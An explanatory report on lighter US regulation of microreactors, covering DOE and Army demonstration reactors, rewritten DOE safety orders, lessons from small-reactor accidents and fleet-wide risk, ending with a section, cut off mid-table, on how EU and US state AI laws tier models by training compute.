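Like those for emergency planning and siting, these requirements all depend on one dose calculation. An error in it could also leave the reactor with lighter operator licences, the company's own fitness-for-duty programme and no resident inspector. Connecticut has a similar concern about the combined effect of the changes, though it accepts that each may be reasonable alone.

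The NRC's conditions for early construction offer a model for a compromise. A company could use that general licence only after someone had built and started a reactor of the same design. The NRC could likewise keep people at the first reactor of each design for a few years, then allow remote operation and infrequent inspection for the copies once the first had a good record. This would add some cost to the first unit but very little to those built after the rules were relaxed.

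## Demonstration reactors authorised by the US energy and defence departments

Microreactor companies need test results to support their safety cases, and they can now get them from a reactor without an NRC licence. The Department of Energy (DOE) and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can each authorise demonstration reactors under their own rules. In October 2026 the NRC completed a rule on how companies may use the results when applying for a commercial licence.

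### Reactors outside the NRC's authority

The DOE and its forerunner have regulated their own reactors since the NRC began work in 1975. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, reports that until recently these were only a handful of reactors on government property.

The Atomic Energy Act also exempts reactors that a company builds "under contract with and for the account of" the department. President Trump relied on those words in Executive Order 14301 of May 2025 to create a pilot programme for private test reactors outside the national laboratories. According to *Expectations for NRC Staff Involvement with Prospective NRC License Applicants* (Groom, 2025), these reactors fall under the DOE because they are meant to establish that a technology works, not that it is commercially suitable. The company signs a contract with the department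 but uses its own money to build the reactor.

A separate order directed the Department of War to start operating an Army-regulated reactor at a domestic base. In October 2025 the Army launched the Janus Program, which will build microreactors to power military sites. Two months later, according to Groom, NRC staff were still learning how the Army's licensing process would work.

### Hazard categories

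The DOE sorts its nuclear facilities into categories by the amount of radioactive material they hold, using a method from the 1992 standard DOE-STD-1027. If a facility holds several substances, its operator divides the quantity of each by the category's threshold for that substance and adds up the results. The facility falls in the category if the total is one or more.

| Hazard category | Where an accident could do significant harm | Facilities in the category |
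|---|---|---|
| 1 | beyond the site | the department's more powerful reactors, and others that officials designate |
| 2 | on the site | facilities with enough material to cause about 1 rem at 100 metres, or enough fissile material for an accidental chain reaction |
| 3 | close to the material | facilities above a lower set of thresholds |
| Below 3 | nowhere | all others |

The 1 rem in the second row is an unmitigated dose, which the Department of Energy (1992) calculated without counting any reduction from safety equipment. A reactor that has barely run contains almost no fission products but enough fissile material for a chain reaction, so even a very small one would normally be in Category 2.

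Facilities in the top three categories need a safety basis, according to the Department of Energy's *Appendix A to Subpart B to Part 830*. It consists mainly of a documented safety analysis, which identifies the hazards and the measures that control them, and technical safety requirements, which are binding operating limits. The builder of a new facility must also submit a preliminary analysis, normally before buying components or starting construction. Facilities below Category 3 need none of these documents, though the department's quality assurance rules still apply.

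Within the top three categories, the depth of the analysis depends on the hazard. A simple facility may need only a short, qualitative analysis, while a complex one needs detailed calculations. This resembles the IAEA's approach, in which the requirement stays the same but meeting it takes less work when the hazard is lower.

The DOE revised the standard for its nuclear energy office in 2025, and the official who approves safety documents may now place a facility in a lower category if the hazard seems small enough. This could help where the quantity of material is a poor guide to the danger, but it replaces a fixed test with one person's judgement. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, had warned in *Review of DOE Nuclear Facility Hazard Categorization Standards* (2020) that operators may miss controls they need if a facility's category is too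 low.

The DOE also accepts a higher accident dose than the NRC accepts for research reactors. In a record supporting its environmental rules for advanced reactors, the Department of Energy (2026) limits the dose outside the site to 25 rem for credible design basis accidents, assuming safety equipment works. Among non-power reactors, the NRC allows 25 rem only for testing facilities, and it would limit Part 57 reactors to 1 rem.

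### The Reactor Pilot Program

The DOE invited applications in June 2025 and looked for mature designs, a plan for obtaining fuel, enough money and readiness to build. In August it announced 11 projects by ten companies: Aalo Atomics, Antares Nuclear, Atomic Alchemy, Deep Fission, Last Energy, Natura Resources, Oklo (two projects), Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy and Valar Atomics. Trump's order set a goal for three reactors to reach criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by 4 July 2026.

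The Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025) describes the review:

1. The company and the DOE sign a contract and then a design agreement. The agreement lists the requirements that will apply and includes an estimate of the worst dose an accident could cause.
2. When the design is about half complete, the company submits its preliminary safety analysis.
3. The company submits a final analysis that describes the reactor as built.
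4. A DOE team checks the equipment, procedures and staff training.
5. The Secretary of Energy approves start-up, and testing begins with the least hazardous steps. The company may continue past certain points only with approval.

The department aims to approve each safety document or send significant comments within 45 days of accepting it, and limits its comments to the safety of workers and the public. For most departmental orders, a company may use NRC or industry standards instead, propose its own equivalent or request an exemption. It may not replace the orders that protect employees who raise concerns and experts who disagree about safety.

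Brumfiel reported that about 30 DOE experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC were reviewing the designs in January 2026. Each company also had access to a "concierge team" that worked to speed up its application and reported directly to the Secretary.

Four reactors reached criticality by the deadline:

| Reactor | Date in 2026 | Place | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor Pilot Program |
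| Valar Ward 250 | 18 June | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Deployable Energy Unity | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad |
| Aalo critical test reactor | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor Pilot Program |

All four ran at "zero power", meaning the chain reaction sustained itself but produced almost no heat. The commercial versions would be much more powerful. Unity is designed to produce 1 MW of electricity, and ExchangeMonitor's *Valar Atomics becomes second company to have advanced unit reach criticality* (2026) gives Valar's output as 5 MW. Aalo tested a full-scale core for a 10 MW plant.

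The DOE declared the goal met on 1 July, after Unity started. But Unity was not part of the pilot programme, as Nuclear News' *Deployable Energy achieves criticality at INL* (2026) pointed out. It belonged to the Launch Pad, which the department created later for other companies that wanted to test designs outside the usual NRC process. The pilot programme's own third reactor, Aalo's, reached criticality at 00:20 on 4 July, according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026).

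The work was fast by nuclear standards. Deployable took about 150 days from the start of its project, and Aalo took eight months from breaking ground. The NRC took 25 months to give Abilene Christian University a construction permit for its 1 MW reactor. This comparison is unfairly favourable to the DOE, because the NRC was reviewing a reactor that would run at power for years.

### The rewritten safety orders

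DOE reactors are subject to federal regulations and to internal directives called orders. The department must ask for public comment before changing a regulation but can change an order without it. In 2025 officials rewrote the orders for the new reactors and shared them with the companies but not the public. Brumfiel obtained more than a dozen of the new orders and found that officials had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total.

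- **Radiation exposure:** The orders no longer require companies to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, a principle known as ALARA. The legal limits remain.
- **Responsibility for equipment:** Companies no longer have to assign an engineer to each critical safety system.
- **Security:** One 23-page order replaced seven directives with more than 500 pages. Detailed requirements for guards' training and working hours disappeared.
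- **Environment:** An older order prohibited most radioactive discharges into public sewers, whereas the new one advises companies to avoid them.
- **Accident investigations:** An official investigation now follows when a worker receives four times the legal dose, instead of twice, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

Christopher Hanson, the former NRC chair, told Brumfiel that relaxing standards in secret would damage public trust. He also doubted that shorter orders would speed up reviews, because the detailed rules had shown companies how to comply. In *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, Lyman (2026) argues on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists that the new standards are vague and hard to enforce.

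The DOE replied that it had shared early copies while developing a faster process, and that it was maintaining safety and security standards. It had put the orders online by late February. Some of the changes have support from outside the administration. Kathryn Huff, who led the department's nuclear energy office until 2024, told Brumfiel that ALARA was worth reconsidering because some organisations had applied it too strictly. But she wanted a public discussion of the weaker environmental rules.

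Changes in wording are better evidence of lost safety than the number of pages cut, because old manuals can contain a lot of repetition and an inspector can enforce a prohibition far more easily than advice. Most of the changes that Brumfiel describes affect routine exposure, waste and security more than the worst accident a reactor could have. The security cuts are the hardest to justify by the reactors' small size, because several of the designs use more highly enriched uranium, which is no less attractive to thieves when the potential accident dose is low.

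DOE has more detailed rules for software control of reactors than the NRC proposed in Part 57. If software controls a DOE test reactor, the safety systems must be physically separate from the software, and an operator must be able to shut the reactor down from outside the reactor room. The company must increase the software's role in stages, with tests at each stage.

### From demonstration to commercial licence

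Companies that want to sell their reactors commercially will generally need an NRC licence. In Executive Order 14300, Trump told the NRC to create a fast approval route for designs that the energy or defence department had tested. NRC reviewers were to consider only the risks of the new use, not those the departments had already addressed.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a more cautious approach in *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, the rule it completed in October 2026. An applicant may cite an earlier authorisation to help show that its safety features work, but it must explain how both that authorisation and any changes in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions satisfy NRC regulations. Part 57 would include a similar provision.

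In response to 136 comments on its April 2026 draft rule, the NRC clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*. The draft had listed an earlier authorisation as a third way to prove a new design, alongside the two in the existing regulation. The final rule makes it a separate option and requires the applicant to show how the authorisation satisfies that regulation.

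Beyond Nuclear (2026) and twelve other groups had asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to withdraw the proposal. They argued that it changed the safety standard and undermined the NRC's independence from the Department of Energy (DOE), which promotes nuclear energy. The final wording partly answers the first objection because it keeps the NRC's own standard. Whether the NRC remains independent depends on how closely its staff check the DOE's work. In the proposal, the NRC expected not to repeat technical reviews that covered the same issues.

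The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supports new reactors, wanted the draft guidance to explain how NRC staff should evaluate and credit earlier analyses. The NRC issued the final guidance on 23 November. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) describes it as a voluntary roadmap to selected NRC requirements, not a complete list. The guidance should help companies plan demonstrations that produce the evidence the NRC will want later.

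NRC staff can observe the DOE's reviews only if the company invites them, and they have no vote. Groom advises the staff to pay particular attention to the design agreement, because many of its elements may match NRC requirements.

### What a short test can establish

The Department of Energy (2026) overstated what the first zero-power test showed when it announced that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". Criticality shows that the designers calculated the core's physics correctly, or nearly so. The companies also showed that they could make and load fuel, build a control system and train a crew. These are achievements, and a test can reveal mistakes that calculations miss.

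But a zero-power test provides almost no evidence about cooling or the release of radioactive material, because the core contains very little heat or radioactivity. By the formulas used earlier, after eight hours at 100 watts the core would hold about 2.6 × 10⁹ Bq of iodine-131, and an hour after shutdown it would give off less than half a watt of decay heat. A plant producing 10 MW of electricity, or about 30 MW of heat, would hold 10 million times as much iodine-131 after a long run and give off about 300 kW of decay heat an hour after shutdown.

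Tests at full power would fill much of this gap, because engineers could measure how the core responds as it heats up and whether it cools itself after shutdown. Deployable plans to work up to full power, and Aalo is building a second reactor, of 10 MW, which it expects to produce electricity in 2027.

Even a year at full power would not show how a reactor ages, because neutrons damage metal and graphite over many years, corrosion is slow, and caesium-137 keeps building up in the fuel. Some evidence of ageing can come from elsewhere, and the DOE encourages companies to use fuels that have already been through long test programmes. It requires closer monitoring of fuels that have not.

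A short run also reveals little about rare faults. If faults occur at random at a rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is:

P(no faults) = e^(−rT)

If serious faults happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. A year without a serious fault therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about three a year. To show from operation alone that a fault happens less than once in 1,000 years, a company would need about 3,000 years of running without one, added up across all its reactors. It has to rely on analysis and component tests instead, which the NRC still has to judge.

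A safe demonstration in the Idaho desert also does not establish that a site near a town is safe. If an accident would cause a dose of 25 rem at the DOE's site boundary, and the dose falls with the square of the distance, it would reach 1 rem five times as far from the reactor. A company that wanted to use Part 57 would need a larger site or evidence of a smaller release.

### Choosing a regulator

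A developer with a new design can now apply to the NRC for a research reactor licence, as Kairos Power did for Hermes, or seek authorisation from the DOE. Natura Resources has done both. Its design has an NRC construction permit at Abilene Christian University, and the company joined the pilot programme. The demand that led to the Launch Pad suggests companies see the DOE's route as easier.

Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), who support the programme, argue that private projects with government help are the fastest way from design to demonstration. Early testing can also improve safety, because a company can find faults while its reactor is still small and has less reason to defend a design on paper. As long as the NRC reviews the commercial version properly, the choice of regulator affects only the first few reactors.

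The main weakness is the energy department's conflict of interest. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In the pilot programme, the Secretary of Energy was responsible for both meeting a public deadline and approving each start-up, and so had a strong reason not to delay. Nothing in the published record shows that this led to an unsafe decision.

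The distinction between testing and commercial use may also become less clear. Aalo expects its second reactor to power a data centre at the Idaho site. If the reactor does so under DOE authorisation, it will be hard to describe as only a test of whether the technology works. Reactors that the Army regulates could supply bases for years without needing an NRC licence. Antares, for example, plans to deploy its reactors at military sites in 2028, according to the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone*.

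The effect of a DOE authorisation on commercial licensing depends largely on whether NRC staff treat it as a source of data or as a decision they should not reopen. Measurements from a test reactor are useful regardless of who approved it, but the DOE's approval is weaker evidence because the company may have negotiated some of the requirements behind it. To account for this, the NRC could require applicants who cite an authorisation to submit the full design agreement, including every exemption the DOE granted. The DOE currently needs the company's permission to share such information.

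## What accidents at small reactors show about lighter rules

Regulators ask for less proof of safety from small reactors because they expect accidents there to do less harm. Four accidents test that premise. At SL-1 in Idaho and RA-2 in Argentina, surges in reactor power killed people near the core. At NRX in Canada and NIST's testing facility in Maryland, fuel melted but nobody died.

| Accident | Rated power | Deaths | Radioactive release |
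|---|---|---|---|
| NRX, 1952 | 30 MW | none | about 10,000 curies of long-lived fission products, in flood water |
| SL-1, 1961 | 3 MW | 3 | about 80 curies of iodine-131 |
| RA-2, 1983 | 0.1 W | 1 | none reported |
| NIST, 2021 | 20 MW | none | under 0.5 millirem to the public |

### Power surges at SL-1 and RA-2

SL-1 was an experimental Army power plant in the Idaho desert. Like microreactor companies today, its designers wanted a long run on one load of fuel. They wanted it to operate for three years with little attention, so they loaded extra uranium and added boron to absorb the surplus neutrons. By late 1960 some of the boron plates had bowed, and the control rods tended to stick.

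On 3 January 1961, eleven days after a shutdown for maintenance, three men were reassembling the control rod drives. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000) concludes from circumstantial evidence that one of the men pulled the central rod out by hand as fast as possible.

A reactor is normally controllable because a small share of its neutrons appear seconds after fission, when certain fission products decay. If someone adds so much reactivity that the chain reaction can grow without these late neutrons, power can multiply within milliseconds. In the SL-1 accident, power grew by a factor of about 2.7 every four milliseconds and peaked near 20,000 MW, more than 6,000 times the rated power. Thermal expansion and steam then stopped the chain reaction, but a steam explosion lifted the reactor vessel about 9 feet. Two of the three men died at once and the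 third died two hours later.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident Briefing Report* estimates that about 80 curies of iodine-131 escaped, an amount it describes as not significant in a remote desert. With the wind, breathing rate and dose coefficient used earlier, a person who breathed the air a few hundred metres away while the whole plume passed would have received about 0.9 rem, just under the limit in the proposed Part 57. The reactor had been shut down for eleven days before the accident, so about 60 per cent of its iodine-131 had already decayed. If the same share of the core's iodine had escaped right after a long run, the dose would have been about 2.4 rem.

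Nobody established why the rod came out. The official board blamed the contractor, Combustion Engineering, for running the reactor in poor condition. It also found that the Atomic Energy Commission had not made clear which of its staff were responsible for continuing safety checks, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024). A commissioner told Congress that future designs would not allow a reactor to start up on the movement of a single rod. The Commission also ordered detailed written procedures for low-power critical facilities. A supervisor at one of them recalled two-page documents growing into thick books, and some reactors at the Idaho site stayed shut for two years.

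RA-2, near Buenos Aires, was a critical assembly that normally produced a tenth of a watt. On 23 September 1983, an operator with 14 years' experience was working alone, rearranging its fuel. The procedure required draining all the water first, because water slows neutrons and makes a chain reaction easier, but the operator drained only part of it. Two fuel elements that should have been removed from the tank were still beside the graphite reflector. The operator then began to insert two more without their neutron-absorbing cadmium plates, and the second was only partly in when the power surged.

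The surge lasted a few tens of milliseconds and released about 10 megajoules, as much energy as RA-2 would produce in three years at its rated power. The operator absorbed about 2,000 rads of gamma rays and 1,700 rads of neutrons, and died two days later. (For gamma rays, a rad is about the same as a rem.) Two people in the control room received about 35 rads each.

The fissions in the surge would have produced roughly 10¹⁰ Bq of iodine-131. If all of it had reached the open air, the formula used for SL-1 would give a dose of about 3 millirem. RA-2's accident, though fatal, would therefore have stayed below a 1 rem public limit by a factor of more than 300.

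Argentina's atomic energy commission found faults in the installation, the procedures and the supervision of experiments. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-66, Supplement 1* (1984) gave American reactor owners a translation of the commission's findings. The NRC expected research reactor owners to check whether the findings applied to them, but did not require a response.

### Melted fuel at NRX and NIST

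NRX was a research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. In *The Chalk River Accident in 1952*, Cross (1980) calls its accident the first destructive one in a reactor that was fairly large for its time. The accident began on 12 December 1952 during preparations for a low-power experiment, when some of the fuel had only temporary cooling through hoses.

Lewis (1953), in *The Accident to the NRX Reactor on December 12, 1952*, describes the sequence:

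1. An operator in the basement opened the wrong valves, which raised at least three of the rods that keep the reactor shut down.
2. The supervisor went down and corrected the valves. Two or three rods failed to drop all the way back, but they dropped far enough to turn off the warning lights.
3. The supervisor telephoned an assistant and named the wrong pair of buttons. Pressing them raised four more rods, and the reactor started up.
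4. The assistant tried to shut it down, but only one of the four rods fell, and it took about a minute and a half.
5. At about 17 MW, the water in the poorly cooled channels boiled. This water had been absorbing neutrons, so its loss drove the power up to between 60 and 90 MW.
6. Staff drained the heavy water that sustained the chain reaction, and the power fell to zero.

The power exceeded 1 MW for only about a minute. Uranium melted, pipes burst, and a million gallons of contaminated cooling water collected in the basement. Staff pumped it through a pipeline to trenches and found no radioactivity in the creek that drained the area. An electrician up a pole beside the exhaust stack received about 0.35 rem. Repairs took just over a year.

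Lewis considered all the operating errors to be within the normal range of human error. Faulty switches had left the reactor without a working circuit to ensure that the other rods were down before the first four went up, and the supervisor had accepted the extra responsibility. Lewis recommended better review and inspection, and keeping one group of rods raised and ready to drop during such work. But Lewis warned that adding many more safety devices might cause a different accident by further complicating a reactor that people already described as having 900 ways to shut it down and one to start it. This is a good argument for simple rules, as long as people follow them and the equipment works.

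At NIST, operators refuelled the reactor on 4 January 2021 and left one fuel element unlatched. Over the next month, starting and stopping the pumps moved the element out of position. On 3 February it got too little cooling water as the reactor reached about half power, and part of it melted. Detectors in the exhaust air triggered an automatic shutdown. Six workers had radioactive material on them and went home that day after decontamination.

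According to the NRC's *Event at the National Institute of Standards and Technology*, inspectors identified seven apparent violations, including inadequate procedures for refuelling, start-up and emergencies. The agency ordered corrective action in August 2022 and allowed the reactor to restart in March 2023. Operators now use a camera to check that every fuel element is latched.

MIT's maximum hypothetical accident also begins with a blocked coolant channel, so the NIST accident partly tests that method. The method worked as an upper limit, because the actual dose was far below the worst case assumed in licensing. But it does not estimate how often such an accident will happen, and NIST had several warnings.

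### What a public dose limit covers

The four cases support the claim that accidents at small reactors do limited harm offsite, though the evidence from SL-1 is less clear. After that accident, Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, argued that thousands of people would have been overexposed if the reactor had stood near a populated area. His union was then challenging the reactor near Detroit in the Supreme Court. According to Idaho National Laboratory, others replied that most of the radioactivity had stayed inside the building, even though it had no engineered containment. The estimate of 0.9 rem gives each side some support because it is far too low to make anyone ill but close to the EPA's emergency guide. A public dose limit directly addresses how much radiation people offsite could receive.

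A reactor's small size does little to protect the people beside the core. McLaughlin and colleagues list 38 accidents in reactors and critical experiments between 1945 and 1997. These killed 12 people, three at SL-1 and nine in work on critical assemblies. In 1971 a team at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow finished an experiment and drained the tank through its emergency valve, which should have made the assembly safer. The rush of water made a plastic base plate sag, so the fuel rods fanned out to nearly the best spacing for a chain reaction, and two people received fatal doses.

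The proposed Part 57 would also use the public dose to decide how closely to regulate a reactor's staff, though other NRC rules limit workers' doses. RA-2 would have counted as "operator-independent" by that measure, even though its operator's mistakes were fatal. A separate test for accidents that could kill someone inside the plant would fix this. Plants that nobody enters while fuel or control rods can move would pass it easily.

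Emergency workers are at risk too. At SL-1, 22 of them received 3 to 27 roentgens (for gamma rays, one roentgen is roughly one rem). A local union complained that some instruments could not measure such high radiation. The testing station could call in specialists from its other reactors, whereas a microreactor in a remote town might depend on the local fire brigade.

Small reactors don't necessarily have fewer accidents, either. Most of the 38 accidents happened at facilities that normally ran at very low power. The list includes two experiments in which researchers deliberately caused a power surge that did more damage than they expected, but it leaves out cooling failures like the one at NIST. All but two happened before 1972, so practice has improved greatly, or people now do fewer dangerous experiments, or both.

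The list does not give an accident rate because it counts accidents but not years of operation. If today's roughly 250 research reactors had each run for 60 years, their combined operating experience would be 15,000 reactor-years, though the true total could easily be half or twice that.

A reactor that damaged its fuel every few years could still meet a public dose limit if each release was small. Even when the public is safe, such an accident can put a reactor out of use for a long time. Fuel damage shut NIST's reactor, used by about 3,000 researchers a year, for two years. A town that relied on one microreactor for heat and electricity would need another source during a shutdown that long.

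### Oversight and complacency

Investigators of the accidents at RA-2 in Argentina and at NIST both found that years without a serious accident had made people too confident. The RA-2 investigators said this overconfidence affected "minor operations", and that more urgent parts of the nuclear programme had taken priority. NIST's own audit committee had warned of complacency in 2019.

*Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023), by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, contains the fullest official criticism. NIST's records showed nine unlatched fuel elements between 1981 and 2009, and at least four partly latched ones between 2016 and 2020. NRC inspectors reviewed the later records and reported no problems. They also reviewed a refuelling procedure that required operators to line up a tool with a mark that did not exist. One NRC official said an inspector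 could have discovered this only by watching the work or talking to the people doing it.

In the five years before the accident, no NRC inspector watched NIST's operators check the latches, although the operators refuelled the reactor about eight times a year. Inspectors averaged 14 direct observations a year at NIST, while NRC guidance recommended about 37. The agency had four qualified inspectors for 30 research and test reactors and allowed four hours for an inspection of fuel handling. It had last thoroughly revised the inspection programme in 2004.

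The NRC Office of the Inspector General also found that the University of Texas reactor ran for nine months with two aluminium-clad fuel elements that needed a stricter temperature limit than its licence set. The fuel was not damaged. The university had asked the NRC in 2008 and 2010 to update the licence, but withdrew both requests after the agency failed to act on them.

NRC staff defended their programme in *Response to the Office of Inspector General's Special Inquiry*. They found no gaps in its coverage and pointed out that the public dose at NIST was tiny and that Congress had asked for minimal regulation of research reactors. They still agreed to schedule more inspections during refuelling and other important work, and to check how owners act on their audit committees' recommendations.

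The small dose supports regulating the NIST reactor more lightly than a power station. It is a weaker defence against criticism of the inspections, because the NRC's existing guidance already told inspectors to favour watching work over reading records. Lighter rules leave fewer chances to catch a mistake, so each check has to be effective. At the NRC's ratio of inspectors to research reactors, 1,000 microreactors would have about 130 inspectors. With fewer, the agency would have to rely more on owners' paperwork.

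### How risk adds up across a fleet

A rule applied to each site separately does not limit the total risk from all of them. Suppose 1,000 microreactors each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a release every year. Together they would average 0.01 releases a year, or one per century. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 per cent.

The risk to a person living beside one reactor would not change, however many others the company sold. The total risk from all the reactors matters for protecting society as a whole, and the regulator reasonably has to protect both society and each neighbour.

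The risks of large plants also add up. A fleet of 1,000 microreactors of 9 MW each would produce as much heat as three 3,000 MW reactors. The table assumes that reactors of every size have the same 1 in 100,000 chance of a release.

| | 1,000 reactors of 9 MW | 3 reactors of 3,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between releases | 100 years | about 33,000 years |
| Iodine-131 in each core | 8.1 × 10¹⁵ Bq | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ Bq |
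| Average release per year if 1 per cent escapes each time | 8.1 × 10¹¹ Bq | 8.1 × 10¹¹ Bq |
| Average release per year if each microreactor stays within 1 rem | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ Bq | 8.1 × 10¹¹ Bq |

If the same share of the iodine escapes from every reactor, the small ones have 333 times as many releases, each 1/333 the size, so the average amount released is the same. Dividing a large reactor into small ones therefore does not by itself reduce expected harm, but it has the benefit of avoiding the rare disaster that forces a whole region to evacuate.

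The last row uses the release that gave 1 rem in the earlier iodine example. If no microreactor releases more than that, the fleet's average release is about 25 times smaller than that of the large plants. This advantage depends on the dose calculations being right, and it could largely disappear if the microreactors were built in densely populated areas.

The assumed frequency is also hard to check. Even if research reactors had run for 15,000 reactor-years without a serious offsite release, that record would rule out only rates above about 1 in 5,000 per reactor per year, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have one release every five years on average. The same fleet would have to run for 300 years without a release to confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000 from experience alone.

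A regulator could set a target for the whole fleet and tighten the requirement for each reactor as the number grew. To keep 1,000 reactors to one release in 1,000 years, each would need a release rate of 1 in a million per year. But the hundredth customer would then face stricter rules than the first for an identical machine. The NRC could avoid this by basing the requirement from the start on the number of reactors a company plans to sell.

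### A defect in every copy

Adding up risks in this way assumes that reactors fail independently, but copies of one design can share a defect. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the design has a hidden defect that makes a release 100 times more likely. With the defect, the 1,000 reactors would average one release a year instead of one per century. That chance roughly doubles the expected number of releases, from 0.01 to 0.02 a year.

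The average combines a 99 per cent chance that the defect does not exist with a 1 per cent chance of repeated accidents across the country. Dividing the reactors among ten designs, with 100 reactors each and the same 1 per cent chance of a defect in each design, would leave the expected number of releases unchanged. The chance of at least one defective design would rise to almost 10 per cent, but one defective design would cause only one release every ten years, so a widespread crisis would be less likely.

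A shared defect could also force every owner to shut down at once. After SL-1, the Army stopped its reactor on the Greenland ice cap until it had reviewed the control rods and operating procedures. If a similar order covered a whole fleet of microreactors, hundreds of towns and factories could lose power together. Generic finality would also make it harder for outsiders to question a design the NRC had already approved.

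Supporters of standard designs can reply that identical reactors also reveal their faults sooner. Suppose the defect causes 100 minor failures for every release. A fleet with one release a year would then have a minor failure about every four days, while a single reactor would have one every ten years. If the company fixed the defect within six months, the fleet would average half a release, compared with 40 if the defect remained for 40 years.

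There is some historical evidence that lessons from accidents improve nuclear safety. After SL-1, the Atomic Energy Commission surveyed all 47 licensed reactors in the United States and changed some of their licences. Around 1960, the United States and Russia each had about one accidental chain reaction a year in plants that process uranium and plutonium. By the late 1960s the rate had fallen to about a tenth of that, which McLaughlin and colleagues attribute partly to lessons from earlier accidents and to specialist safety staff.

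But a fleet learns faster only if someone recognises minor failures and tells the other owners about them. NIST's operators recorded their trouble with partly latched fuel, but neither NIST nor the NRC acted on it in time. The mandatory fault reports that the attorneys general want would have to cover such failures even when the public received no radiation dose, and the NRC would need staff to look for patterns across the reports.

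## How AI laws and company policies sort models into tiers

The European Union and three American states have put extra duties on developers of the most powerful AI models, though no American or European regulator licenses models as the NRC licenses reactors. These laws identify such models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The state laws also consider the developer's revenue. The largest AI companies have their own safety policies, whose requirements depend on whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

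### Estimating training compute

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and software adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. For each token, a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

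training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to cross the higher threshold.

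A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their useful speed and the length of the run. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290. Companies book this capacity in advance, so they usually know before training starts which compute thresholds a model will cross. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the preamble to the EU's law relies on this advance knowledge.

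The formula covers only the initial training. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards good answers. Generating those attempts takes a lot of compute. The state laws count the compute used for this and for any other fine-tuning by the developer, so a company that used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on initial training and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning would cross the 10²⁶ line. Experts disagree about how well compute tracks danger, but a developer can at least calculate compute early.

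### The European Union's two tiers

The EU's AI Act has a lower tier for general-purpose models and an upper tier for those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model is in the lower tier if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would fall just short, at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

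A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

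A developer can also try to rebut the presumption. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the company may then argue from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk. In effect, a company that meets the compute threshold has to make this argument, which is then decided on the model's capabilities.

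The EU amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change the 10²⁵ figure. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, and is reviewing it.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces these rules. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk. Models that pose systemic risk form the upper tier, and their providers must also test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. These providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

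### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

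The laws address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The other two laws use the same definition.

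| Duty under the state laws | Models up to 10²⁶ FLOP | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
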